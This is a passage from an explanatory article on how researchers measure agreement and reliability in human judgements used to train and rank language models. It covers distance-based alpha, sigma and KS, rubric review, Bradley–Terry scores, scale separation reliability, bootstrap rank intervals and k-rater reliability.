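The lowest-agreement set did worst on all four qualities, and no set did best on all of them. The highest-agreement set did best on factual consistency but worse than the balanced and random sets on coherence and relevance. The random set had the best average across the four qualities. The researchers argue that maximising agreement fills a dataset with easy comparisons that teach a model only superficial differences. The lowest-agreement set's poor result is unsurprising, since a pair that splits people 11 to 11 contains no information about which summary most people prefer.

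Both studies changed which pairs or judgements went into training. Neither had people judge the same pairs again with better instructions, so they don't show whether raising agreement that way improves a model.

Filtering also doesn't train a model to detect divided opinion. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and found that the gap between the scores of two responses was almost as large when people disagreed as when they agreed. One model, trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores, scored the favoured response an average of 1.57 points higher on pairs with high agreement and 1.22 points higher on disputed pairs. Training on every individual label didn't solve the problem. Models that predicted a range of scores for each response, rather than a single score, better distinguished disputed pairs from agreed ones.

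Other researchers also try to preserve disagreement between annotators. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) converts individual votes into "soft" labels that reflect how divided people were, and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) urges developers to publish each annotator's label. A developer who keeps the individual votes can train one model with a filter and one without, then compare them, which is no longer possible once only the combined labels remain.

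## Why can two written answers not be scored for agreement, and what is checked instead?

Production tasks have no shared list of labels, so agreement could only be scored by matching the wording, which is a poor guide to quality. Suppose two writers are asked how to get wine out of a carpet. One might say "Blot the wine, then dab on cold water" and the other "Cover it with salt and vacuum once dry". Both answers are reasonable, but they don't share a single word, so their percent agreement is 0%. Two careless writers might both copy the same bad advice, "Rub in some bleach", from a website, and their percent agreement would be 100%.

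Instead of checking whether two written answers match, researchers can measure how similar they are or check each one directly. Similarity mostly shows whether people answered the right question, so someone has to check each text to find out whether they answered it well.

### How much do good answers differ?

Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023), in *What Comes Next?*, trace the variation in human writing to two sources. First, people may want to say different things. Asked "How is your day?", one person might reply "Fantastic, thank you!" and another "I asked you first". Second, people who want to say the same thing can word it differently. A single writer can vary in both ways too. An expert who simplifies a complicated sentence twice may split it in two the first time and reorder it the second. Repeating a task is therefore a poor test of a writer, because a different second answer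 may be just as good as the first.

Giulianelli and colleagues measured this variation in four collections of texts where several people had responded to the same input. They took pairs of responses and calculated three distances, each from 0 to 1:

- **Words:** the share of words in the two texts that have no match in the other text.
- **Grammar:** the same calculation for pairs of neighbouring parts of speech, such as an adjective followed by a noun.
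- **Meaning:** a language model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the distance depends on the angle between the two lists.

For example, two translators rendered "reacted cautiously" in German as "vorsichtig reagiert" and "zurückhaltend reagiert". The phrases mean nearly the same thing, but one word in each has no match, so the word distance is 2/4, or 0.5.

| Task | Inputs | Responses to each | How much people varied |
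|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a sentence into German | 500 | 10 | Little, but more in words and meaning than in simplification |
| Simplify a sentence | 2,000 | 10 | Little, but more in grammar than in translation |
| Write a story from a prompt | 759 | 5 to 92 | Little in grammar, much more in words and meaning |
| Reply in a conversation | 1,028 | 5 | The most of the four tasks on all three measures |

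Many pairs of conversational replies had no words or grammatical patterns in common. The collection methods may explain part of this. Some people wrote several replies to the same conversation and could deliberately vary them, while the storytellers posted on a public forum where they could read each other's stories.

How much the answers vary also depends on the prompt. In one conversation, the last speaker had to take a business call, and all five people wrote short replies such as "Sure! Go ahead." A large distance between two replies would be odd there but normal in most other conversations, so no single distance can serve as a cut-off for bad writing.

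### Alpha with a distance between texts

The best attempt to make agreement statistics work for written text uses Krippendorff's alpha with a measure of distance between whole texts. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (Braylan, Alonso and Lease, 2022) tests this on seven kinds of data, including translations.

They calculate observed disagreement from within-item distances, such as the distance between two answers to the carpet question. They calculate the disagreement expected by chance from between-item distances, such as the distance between an answer about carpets and one about tax returns. Between-item distances show how far apart answers would be if people wrote them without looking at the prompt.

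Alpha compares the average distance between texts on the same item with the average distance between texts on different items, and ignores how much the distances vary. Braylan and colleagues show this with two made-up datasets. In both, two texts on the same item are on average two-thirds as far apart as two texts on different items, so alpha is 0.33. In one dataset, the distances stay close to their averages, so almost any two texts on the same item are closer than texts on different items. In the other, the distances vary so much that the two groups of distances largely overlap.

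Braylan and colleagues propose two measures that use all the distances:

- **Sigma (σ)** is the share of within-item distances that are unusually small by the standard of the between-item distances. A distance counts as unusually small if fewer than 5% of between-item distances fall below it. Sigma is 0.98 for the first made-up dataset and 0.26 for the second.
- **KS**, named after the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, is the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions. If 90% of within-item distances are 0.6 or less, but only 10% of between-item distances are, the gap at 0.6 is 0.8. KS is the largest gap at any distance.

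They recommend choosing the distance with the highest KS, then using sigma to judge the data. These are their results for a set of Japanese sentences that crowdworkers translated into English:

| Distance | What it compares | Alpha | KS | Sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein | Single-character edits | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| BLEU | Shared words and short phrases | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| GLEU | The same, adapted to single sentences | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
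| BERTScore | Words in context, using a language model | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

KS ranks the four distances in the order Braylan and colleagues expected from earlier research. Alpha ranks character edits above both BLEU and GLEU, although character edits don't measure meaning. All four alphas are far below Krippendorff's lower threshold of 0.667, so a developer who applied the usual cut-offs would reject these translations whichever distance they chose.

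Sigma is easier to interpret, but it also depends heavily on the distance function. The same translations score 0.54 with one function and 0.90 with another. Braylan and colleagues therefore treat sigma as a lower bound, because a crude distance function can miss real similarities.

### What a distance score can and cannot detect

Written answers to the same question easily score above chance. Two people who answer the carpet question will probably both mention carpets, wine and stains, so their answers will be more similar to each other than to an answer about tax returns. A high sigma therefore shows mainly that people responded to the prompt they were given.

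If many workers typed random text, or if a software fault attached answers to the wrong prompts, the within-item distances would be about as large as the between-item ones. Braylan and colleagues say that a high sigma makes widespread confusion or spam unlikely but does not guarantee that the data are useful. They treat a low sigma as a reason to investigate the data, not to discard them.

The distance between answers is a poor guide to their quality. The people who collected the Japanese translations encouraged beginners in English to take part and got more varied quality than usual, yet sigma was 0.90 with the best distance measure. Copied answers would score even higher, however bad they were. The opposite instructions "mix bleach with ammonia" and "never mix bleach with ammonia" are also much closer in wording than the advice about blotting and the advice about salt.

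Giulianelli and colleagues found a similar problem in replies from an early chatbot. In one conversation that included a marriage proposal, their distance measures showed the chatbot's replies varying in much the same way as people's. But one of those replies, "It's not a question of the strength or weakness of the plot," was off topic.

Better measures of meaning help when each text names something specific. In *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations*, Wullschleger, Kreis and colleagues (2026) tested this with medical terms that have known synonyms. They simulated two annotators who used different names for the same conditions, then changed the second annotator's condition in some cases. They knew the true kappa, so they could check how closely each similarity measure reproduced it.

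Embeddings worked well when the substituted conditions were unrelated to the originals, but their errors grew considerably when the conditions were closely related or had similar names. Wullschleger and colleagues recommend asking a model whether each text implies the other instead. *IMPACTeen* (2026), a dataset about persuasion and manipulation in teenagers' communication, still uses embeddings to approximate agreement on annotators' written comments.

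Wullschleger and colleagues also used real notes by radiologists, who had separately ticked the abnormalities they saw in each chest X-ray. Agreement calculated by exact matching of the notes differed from the kappa for the ticked boxes by 0.375, compared with 0.061 for the best measure. But the best measure on one dataset could do badly on another. One language model was off by 0.005 on captions of skin conditions and by 0.258 on the X-rays. Without the ticked boxes, a researcher would not have known which result to trust.

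Even a perfect measure of meaning would not let us score chatbot answers for agreement, because two people who answer the carpet question can recommend different methods and both be right. Radiologists who describe the same X-ray, by contrast, should report the same abnormalities, so a difference in meaning between their reports is a real disagreement.

### Reviewing text against written criteria

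A reviewer can grade each text separately, without a second writer. *Model-in-the-Loop (MILO)* (Wang, Stevens and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta did this when it collected human-written answers to questions about images to train its Llama 3 models. A reviewer grades each answer on several criteria, and software combines the grades into a weighted score. If the score is too low, the answer goes back to its writer with feedback and stays out of the training data.

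In their example, helpfulness and truthfulness each count for 30% and harmlessness for 40%. An answer with grades of 3, 2 and 5 out of 5 scores

0.3 × 3/5 + 0.3 × 2/5 + 0.4 × 5/5 = 70%

This answer might pass despite scoring 2 for truthfulness. A developer who cares about facts would do better to set a minimum for each criterion as well as for the total.

Wang, Stevens and colleagues also tested whether a Llama 3 model could do the reviewing. It graded 397 answers as "Good", "Minimum" or "Insufficient" on four criteria: comprehensiveness, grammar and presentation, following instructions, and tone. Researchers gave the same grades as the model on all four criteria for 79.55% of the answers.

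This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers saw the AI's grades before saying whether they agreed, which probably pulled their judgements towards the AI's. Averaged over the four criteria, the AI's grades also matched the researchers' about 89% of the time, but the researchers gave "Good" about 90% of the time. A program that graded everything "Good" would have matched them about as often without identifying any bad answers.

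The models in that study are now old, and newer projects often use much more specific criteria. For *MKA*, experts wrote 14,284 criteria for 200 professional tasks, an average of 71 per task. Each criterion states a value or feature the finished work should have, so a reviewer can check it without solving the task again. For the carpet question, such a criterion would be "warns against mixing bleach with ammonia" rather than "is helpful".

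The AI reviewer in *MKA* gave the same verdict as human experts 96.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.91. The experts' near-perfect agreement with each other, described earlier, was measured on a selected set of criteria. The researchers kept only the more heavily weighted ones and removed some redundant checks that good work had passed. Criteria this specific also take a long time to produce. An expert spent three to eight hours on each task, including gathering the files, solving the task and writing the criteria. A reviewer who checks only the listed criteria will also miss any fault that their writer didn't think of.

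Prompts need reviewing too, since writing them is also a production task. Every task in *GDPval* had at least three human reviews, and five on average. Reviewers left detailed comments, and the tasks were revised between reviews.

### Checking one statement at a time

Instead of grading a whole answer, a reviewer can check its statements separately. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-Eval*, compared the two approaches on answers to 100 real patients' questions. Each question had one answer from a physician and two from language models. Six other physicians did the reviewing, with three for each answer. They rated some answers as a whole, and for others they rated six randomly chosen sentences. These are the kappas between reviewers:

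| What they judged | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Is it medically correct? | 0.74 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Is it relevant to the question? | 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| Does it communicate the risks? | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.43 |

The ranges come from two ways of combining the sentence ratings. This version of kappa assumes that reviewers choosing by chance would pick each option equally often, so reviewers who approved every sentence without reading it would score 1. The values for correctness may therefore be high partly because few sentences were wrong.

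The contrast between correctness and relevance is still informative. A physician can usually tell whether "ibuprofen can irritate the stomach" is true without reading the rest of the answer, but its relevance depends on what the patient asked and what the other sentences say. Sentence-by-sentence checking is also poorly suited to finding omissions, because when a warning is missing there is no sentence to rate. The physicians reported that sentences were harder to rate when context mattered.

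Rating six sentences took nearly twice as long as rating the whole answer (460 seconds compared with 239). Ratings based on three sentences correlated strongly with those based on six, so rating only three could save a developer about half the time. But a reviewer who reads only three sentences may miss one that recommends a dangerous dose.

Reviewers agree much less when they have to find the errors themselves. In *Large Language Models as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) asked 50 crowdworkers, the best of 230 candidates on a qualification task, to mark mistakes in AI-written weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports. They measured the overlap between two people's marks with an F1 score, which is 1 if the marks coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. The average score was between 0.13 and 0.21, depending on whether the type of error also had to match.

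James notes that F1 has no standard scale for what counts as good, so the low score could have meant many things. Reviewers might have found different real mistakes, or marked the same mistake with different boundaries. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) attributes its low agreement on a similar task (alpha of 0.37) partly to unclear boundaries and the subjectivity of one error type, "Misleading".

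Kasner and colleagues examined 108 of the marks and judged only 45.3% correct, so in this case low agreement did accompany poor data. This is to be expected when the source data determine the right answer, such as how many goals a team scored.

### Comparing texts without knowing who wrote them

A third method is to show reviewers two texts for the same prompt, hide where each came from, and ask which is better. Wang, Stevens and colleagues used it to test whether AI help improved their annotators' writing. Two groups of ten annotators answered the same 714 questions about images. One group could see an AI's draft and was told to use it as a starting point but not copy it. Other people then compared the two answers to each question. They could call a tie, and did so for about half the questions when judging helpfulness and two-thirds when judging honesty, meaning factual accuracy.

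| Type of question | Number | More helpful, with AI / without | More honest, with AI / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 714 | 26% / 23% | 16% / 16% |
| Text understanding | 45 | 31% / 11% | 31% / 13% |
| Scene understanding | 40 | 11% / 18% | 13% / 47% |

Judging by the overall figures, the drafts seem to have made little difference, but they helped with some questions and did harm on others. On scenes, annotators sometimes repeated things the AI had made up. Answers written with the drafts were also 39% longer and took 23% more time.

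A distance score could easily have been misleading here. If several annotators had started from the same draft, their answers, including any invented details, would probably have become more alike, which would have raised sigma even as accuracy fell.

Another option is to compare a person's text with a model's. In *GDPval*, experts compared work by other professionals with work by AI models on 220 tasks. They rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in that 2025 study, as good as or better than the professionals' work 47.6% of the time. This test is practical for someone who buys written answers to train a model. If reviewers don't prefer the purchased answers to what the model already writes, training on them may not improve it much.

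An answer can reveal its source even when the names are hidden. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok, a model from xAI, occasionally referred to itself by name. The method also turns the check into a preference task, so the same problems with measuring agreement apply. Expert comparisons are also slow, so some researchers now use AI judges instead. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which applies the *GDPval* method to AI's energy use, one such judge agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons.

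### Keeping several reference answers

Developers can also compare a new text with answers they already know to be good, but one reference is rarely enough. The ten translators in Giulianelli and colleagues' data rendered "reacted cautiously" in six different ways. A new translation that used one of these, "reagierten verhalten", would look wrong if the only reference had "vorsichtig reagiert", because the two phrases share no words. With all ten translations as references, it would match one exactly.

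This works for translation because the source sentence largely determines what the translator has to say. Giulianelli and colleagues argue that even a handful of references can't represent all the reasonable stories or conversational replies. A developer could collect ten answers about wine stains and still have none that suggests calling a professional cleaner.

They therefore compare a new text's distances from the references with the distances among the references themselves, rather than checking whether it matches any one of them. To see how large a difference to expect, they split people's texts into two groups and compare the groups. The same approach could flag a new annotator whose answers are unlike everyone else's, although that annotator might be the only expert in the group. It also needs many references, and the five replies per conversation were too few to split into groups.

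In *MKA*, experts produced a model solution for each task, but the AI reviewer checks submissions only against a list of criteria. A submission can therefore pass even if it looks nothing like the expert's solution.

### Training a model on the text

If the writing is meant to improve a model, the most direct test is to train one on it and measure the result. *WorkFactory* (2026) does this with generated professional tasks. Its 27-billion-parameter model reached an Elo rating of 1612 on a version of *GDPval* with AI judges, compared with 975 for Qwen3.6-27B, a general-purpose model of the same size. By the usual Elo formula, a 637-point gap means the higher-rated model would win about 39 of every 40 comparisons.

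A gap that large is hard to dismiss, but the study covers generated tasks, not answers that people wrote. Comparing two finished models also doesn't show which part of the training caused the difference. A clean test of written answers would train two copies of one model on the same prompts. One copy would learn from all the answers and the other only from those that passed review, with equal numbers of examples. Wang, Stevens and colleagues expected AI review to improve the models that Meta trained on the answers, but none of their three experiments compared models trained with and without that review.

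This kind of test also evaluates only the collection as a whole, so if the model gets worse, the developer still has to read the answers to find out which ones caused it.

### Agreement between reviewers

Once reviewers give grades or verdicts, there are shared labels again, so a developer can calculate kappa or alpha in the normal way. The result measures agreement among the reviewers, not whether the writers agreed with each other or wrote well. In *MKA*, experts gave the same verdict on almost every criterion, but even the best AI model met only 73% of the criteria by weight, so the experts were often agreeing that the work was wrong.

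Reviewer agreement is most useful for factual errors, because a statement about a dose or a football score has one correct label. If two physicians disagree about whether a sentence is medically correct, a third can look it up. Overall quality has no single correct answer, so an expert who cares about accuracy and one who cares about layout can reasonably prefer different reports. The experts in *GDPval* agreed on 71% of comparisons.

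Agreement on broader criteria can be almost as high as on factual ones if the criteria are specific enough. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), trained annotators and an AI judge checked the same 3,864 criteria for a medical assistant's answers. In English, they agreed on 96.5% of the criteria about factual accuracy and 93.6% of those about the use of context.

Some researchers report high agreement even on general ratings of quality. *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports overall agreement of 0.84 on ratings of headlines, translations, summaries and other generated text. Agreement was lowest, at 0.70 to 0.77, for paraphrases, where people may differ on how far a rewording can depart from the original.

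These figures come from an index that compares the spread of the ratings with the widest possible spread, in which half the raters choose the top of the scale and half choose the bottom. On a five-point scale, random ratings would score about 0.5, so 0.84 is less impressive than a kappa of 0.84 would be. Raters who gave every text a 4 would get a perfect score of 1, even though their ratings would not distinguish good texts from bad ones.

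## Can a ranking be reliable when single judgements are not?

Suppose a developer compares chatbots A and B on 1,000 prompts, with one judgement per prompt, and people prefer A's response 550 times. A's win rate, meaning the share of comparisons it wins, is 55%. The 95% confidence interval is

0.55 ± 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 1,000) = 0.55 ± 0.03

or about 52% to 58%. The whole interval is above 50%, so the developer has good evidence that people prefer A overall. But if opinion splits 55 to 45 on every prompt, two people who judge the same pair will agree only 50.5% of the time, and kappa will be 0.01. By the usual cut-offs the data are worthless, yet they answer the developer's question.

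With only 100 prompts, a 55% win rate has an interval of about 45% to 65%, which is too wide to show which chatbot is better. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends a slightly different formula, the Wilson interval, because it is more accurate for win rates near 0% or 100%. For 550 wins in 1,000, the two formulas give almost the same result.

Both formulas assume the judgements are independent. That is reasonable if 1,000 different people each judge one prompt, but not if ten people judge 100 prompts each and some of them generally like A's style more than others do. If these leanings have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the interval widens to roughly 48% to 62%, and A's lead is no longer clear.

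With one judgement per prompt, the developer couldn't calculate an agreement score anyway. Some published datasets have the same design. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, tested AI judges against human comparisons of 1,271 arguments on 20 debate topics. Each of the 13,952 pairs had only one crowdworker's judgement, so there was no agreement to report. The dataset's creators had instead required workers to have an approval rate of at least 95% on the crowdsourcing platform. But each argument appeared in about 22 pairs, so we can still ask how reliable the ranking is.

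### The Bradley–Terry model

Win rates can mislead when there are more than two systems, because a system that mostly faces weak opponents will win more often. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, allows for this. It gives each system a score, v, and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference between two scores:

P(A beats B) = e^(vA − vB) / (1 + e^(vA − vB))

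Jones and Davies (2023), in *Comparative judgement in education research*, give an example with three pieces of student work that score 1.65, 1.54 and −0.72. The model predicts that the first will beat the second 53% of the time and the third 91% of the time. These predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change them.

Software finds the scores that make the observed choices most likely. It is easier to follow the steps with strengths, s = e^v, because A's chance of beating B is then simply sA / (sA + sB). Every system starts with a strength of 1, and the software repeatedly updates each one:

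new strength = wins / (sum over opponents of: comparisons with that opponent / combined strength of the two)

Suppose each pair of chatbots from X, Y and Z is compared ten times. X wins 15 of its 20 comparisons, Y wins 9 and Z wins 6. In the first round, X's new strength is 15 / (10/2 + 10/2) = 1.5, Y's is 0.9 and Z's is 0.6. The second round uses these values and gives 1.68, 0.83 and 0.53. After more rounds the ratios between the strengths settle, and the scores are 0.74, −0.15 and −0.59.

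| Comparison | Wins for the first chatbot | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 7 of 10 | 71% |
| Y against Z | 6 of 10 | 61% |
| X against Z | 8 of 10 | 79% |

The basic model does not allow for ties. To handle them, the Chatbot Arena website counts a vote for one side as two wins and a tie as one win for each side, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025).

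Each score has a standard error, which measures how precise it is:

standard error = 1 / √(sum of p × (1 − p) over all the item's comparisons)

Here p is the model's predicted chance that the item wins. A comparison with a 53% favourite adds 0.249 to the sum, while one with a 91% favourite adds only 0.082. Close pairs therefore add the most precision to a score, although they bring kappa closer to zero. Dropping them to raise agreement would remove the comparisons that distinguish similar systems.

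All this depends on the model fitting the data. If the majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce those choices. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of Chatbot Arena, notes that the confidence intervals are valid only if the model's assumptions are met.

### Split-half and scale separation reliability

Education researchers use the same model to grade essays and other student work, a method called comparative judgement. They have two common ways to check the resulting scores.

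Split-half reliability is the easier measure to interpret. Researchers randomly divide the raters into two groups, fit the model to each group's choices, and correlate the two sets of scores. They repeat this with new random groups, typically 100 times, and report the median correlation. The two groups must have compared the same items but not necessarily in the same pairs, so the method can work when only one rater judges each pair.

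Each group has only half the data, so the correlation understates the reliability of the full ranking. A standard correction for a correlation r is 2r / (1 + r), which turns 0.79 into 0.88.

Scale separation reliability (SSR) needs no splitting. It compares the spread of the scores with their standard errors:

SSR = (variance of the scores − average squared standard error) / variance of the scores

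If the scores have a variance of 4 and the average squared standard error is 0.8, SSR is (4 − 0.8) / 4 = 0.8. An estimated 80% of the variance then comes from real differences between the items and 20% from imprecise estimates.

Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues (2017), in *Scale Separation Reliability*, checked whether SSR also shows how well different raters' rankings would match. Across 26 groups of assessors, who had judged things like essays, CVs and designers' mood boards, the average SSR was 0.80. They concluded that SSR was a fairly good estimate of split-half reliability, but their standard was lenient. On their most pessimistic estimate, SSR could exceed the split-half correlation by about 0.4, so an SSR of 0.80 might accompany a correlation of only about 0.40.

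More comparisons don't always make up for raters' lack of expertise. In one dataset, nine medical professors compared students' reflections on an internship. Each piece appeared in about 19 comparisons, and scale separation reliability (SSR) was 0.77. When 35 laypeople judged the same work, SSR was 0.67, even though each piece appeared in about 30 comparisons.

### How many comparisons are enough?

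Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 datasets, about three-quarters of them from education. Median SSR was 0.91 and median split-half reliability was 0.79. They recommend collecting ten times as many comparisons as there are items. For 40 essays that means 400 comparisons, and each essay appears in about 20 because every comparison involves two essays. They also recommend an SSR of at least 0.8, instead of the usual 0.7. In their simulation, when SSR for half the raters was above 0.8, the correlation between the two halves was above 0.7 in 32 of 35 datasets.

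The exceptions include three taste tests, of cold-brew coffee, ice cream and pizza, where SSR stayed below 0.8 even though each product appeared in more than 100 comparisons. Kinnear and colleagues suggest this is because people often disagree about food. In another dataset, from nine novice raters, SSR was 0.76 but split-half reliability was only 0.26. Each half had only four or five people, so a few differences of opinion could change the ranking.

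SSR can miss such differences because its standard errors depend on the number of comparisons, regardless of who made them. One person who compared thousands of pairs could produce an SSR close to 1, but the scores would describe only that person's preferences.

Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma (2022), in *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment*, list three situations in which earlier work suggested that SSR overstates reliability:

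- Software chooses each new pair based on the results so far. Among the 101 datasets, average SSR was 0.92 with this method and 0.85 without it when each item had a similar number of comparisons.
- Raters have different underlying rankings, as people with different tastes do.
- The items are close in quality, with a true variance below 1. The evidence for this one is weaker.

Crompvoets and colleagues then simulated the simpler case of randomly chosen pairs and raters who share one ranking. They recommend at least 41 comparisons per item before trusting SSR as a measure of how reliable the ranking is. The ranking itself is usually reliable after about 20 comparisons per item, which is roughly the number Kinnear and colleagues recommend.

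SSR also rises when the items are more varied, just as kappa rises when the pairs are easier. Suppose five good chatbots have scores with a variance of 0.2 and an average squared standard error of 0.1, which gives an SSR of 0.5. If adding one very weak chatbot raises the variance to 1 and leaves the average error the same, SSR rises to 0.9, although the order of the good chatbots is no more certain. A developer choosing between the top two needs to know how uncertain those two scores are.

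### Confidence intervals for ranks

The bootstrap is a common way to estimate that uncertainty. A computer draws votes at random from the original set, putting each one back before drawing the next, until it has a new set of the same size. Some votes appear several times and others not at all. The computer then fits the model to the new set and records each system's rank. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of a system's ranks form its interval.

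*SWE-Duel* (2026) applied this to contests between eleven AI coding agents, each a model combined with software that lets it work on code. These are four of the results:

| Agent | 95% interval for its rank |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with Codex | 1 to 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with mini-swe-agent | 1 to 6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max with mini-swe-agent | 4 to 8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro with mini-swe-agent | 9 to 11 |

A ranking can be reliable about large differences even if it provides almost no information about small ones. Here, the data couldn't separate any two systems ranked next to each other, but GPT-5.5 with Codex was clearly ahead of Gemini-3.1-Pro.

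Researchers can also measure how quickly a ranking stabilises as more people vote. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), people compared computer-generated speech in Indian languages. The target was a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with the ranking from all the raters. Reaching it took about 200 raters for five systems but only about 100 for seven.

The target may explain this odd result. Swapping two neighbouring systems lowers the correlation to 0.90 with five systems but only to 0.96 with seven, so the larger ranking can meet the target despite such a mistake. The test is also somewhat lenient because the full ranking includes the smaller group's votes.

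Even a large number of votes doesn't make first place secure if the top systems are close. Huang and colleagues looked for the votes whose removal would change a ranking most. Removing 0.003% of the votes, which would be one or two in a dataset of 50,000, changed the top model on Chatbot Arena. This is a worst case because they chose which votes to remove. Removing the same number at random would rarely matter. But it shows that the top two models were practically tied. Rankings from MT-Bench were more robust, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its expert raters and carefully written prompts.

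### Averaging several raters on each item

A developer who needs a dependable label for each item, rather than an average over many prompts, can ask several people about each item and average their answers. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, point out that researchers often do this but then report the agreement between single raters, which understates the reliability of the averages they use.

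They define k-rater reliability as the agreement, corrected for chance, between one set of averages from k raters and another set from k different raters. If r is the reliability of a single rating, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of k ratings:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With a single-rater value of 0.25 and ten raters, this is 2.5 / 3.25, or 0.77.

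| Reliability of one rating | Average of 3 | Average of 10 | Average of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

Wong and Paritosh tested this on WordSim-353, a dataset in which 13 people rated how similar the two words in each of 353 pairs are. The reliability of a single rating was 0.59, and the formula predicts 0.95 for the average of all 13. They then had crowdworkers repeat the exercise twice. The two new sets of averages had an alpha of 0.94, compared with 0.57 for single ratings. The formula came close to these results even when they gave it only two ratings per word pair.

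The formula applies to averages of numerical ratings. Wong and Paritosh knew of no equivalent for majority votes between two options, but we can calculate the reliability of such votes directly if we know how opinion splits. Suppose opinion divides 70 to 30 on every pair, which gives a kappa of 0.16 for single raters. A panel of eleven will side with the more popular response 92% of the time, so two such panels will agree on 86% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.71. But if opinion divides 55 to 45, kappa between the panels will be only 0.07.

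Averaging can't help if single ratings contain no shared signal, as the first row of the table shows. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) found a case close to this. For most of the qualities that crowdworkers rated, the reliability of a single rater was zero and the reliability of the averages was near zero, partly because some raters were consistently stricter than others. The raters agreed moderately well on which conversations were better, so direct comparisons might have worked.

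Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both the single-rater value, which describes the labelling process, and the k-rater value, which describes the data that people will use.

### When a ranking depends on who the raters were

Most of these methods can make a ranking look more reliable than it is if only a few people made the judgements. *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026) reports this problem in its own benchmark. Eight language models each summarised the emotion of a sentence in one to five emojis. Three Bangla speakers rated every model's emojis for 290 sentences on a five-point scale, giving 6,960 ratings with an alpha of 0.014.

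With so many ratings, the average scores still seemed to separate the models. In a conventional test, which averages the three raters' scores and then compares the models sentence by sentence, 19 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the raters as a sample from a larger population, no pair differed significantly.

The F statistic for the overall test divides the differences between models by a measure of noise, and the result depends on which measure is used. F is 18.62 when noise is the variation left over after accounting for models, raters and sentences, and a value that large would almost never occur by chance. F falls to 0.59, a value consistent with chance, when noise is how much the raters disagree about which models are better. The first result is good evidence of what these three people preferred, but the second means that three people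 are too few to show what Bangla speakers in general prefer.

Removing one rater at a time has dramatic effects:

| Panel | Top model | Rank of Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| All three raters | Gemma 3 27B | 3 |
| Without rater 1 | Claude 3 Haiku | 1 |
| Without rater 2 | Gemma 3 27B | 4 |
| Without rater 3 | Mistral Large | 8 |

The raters disagreed partly because their tastes differed. Models that used more emojis generally got higher scores, but this came mainly from one rater, whose ranking of the models correlated 0.95 with the number of emojis. For another rater the correlation was −0.26. When Sadab and Sakhawat compared only summaries with equal numbers of emojis, Gemini 2.0 Flash moved from sixth place to first.

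Sadab and Sakhawat estimated the reliability of the models' average scores with a coefficient, G, that has separate terms for different kinds of noise. The largest term, disagreement between raters about the models, shrinks only when raters are added. G was 0.34 with three raters. Sadab and Sakhawat calculated that reaching 0.8 would take 27 raters, and that no number of sentences would be enough with only three.

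Even 27 may be optimistic. An F below 1 means that the models' averages differed by less than the raters' disagreement alone would typically produce. The wider population may therefore consider the models equally good, in which case no panel could rank them reliably. The study had only three raters, which is too few to tell whether this is the case.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) found that the same mistake affects larger panels. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, they used a dataset in which 123 people had each rated the safety of the same 350 conversations. They simulated two models, one that matched people's ratings and one with 30% of its ratings randomly changed, and tested whether the difference between them was significant.

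With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the analysis treated the ratings of each conversation as coming from unrelated people, and 0.045 when it accounted for the same people having rated many conversations. (A lower p-value means stronger evidence of a difference.) In a second dataset, where groups of people had rated comments in batches, accounting for the groups raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result from 500 to 2,500.

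The remedy is to resample raters as well as prompts when calculating a bootstrap interval, which requires a record of who made each judgement. *STABLEVAL* (2026) similarly proposes measuring how much a ranking changes when it is based on a random subset of the annotators. But neither method can show how the ranking would change with a different kind of rater.

### Experts and crowdworkers on the same pairs

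*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) tested this with MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of responses from six models. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs, so their joint verdict often depends on a tie-breaking rule. Jha's main analysis avoids this by using only the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other.

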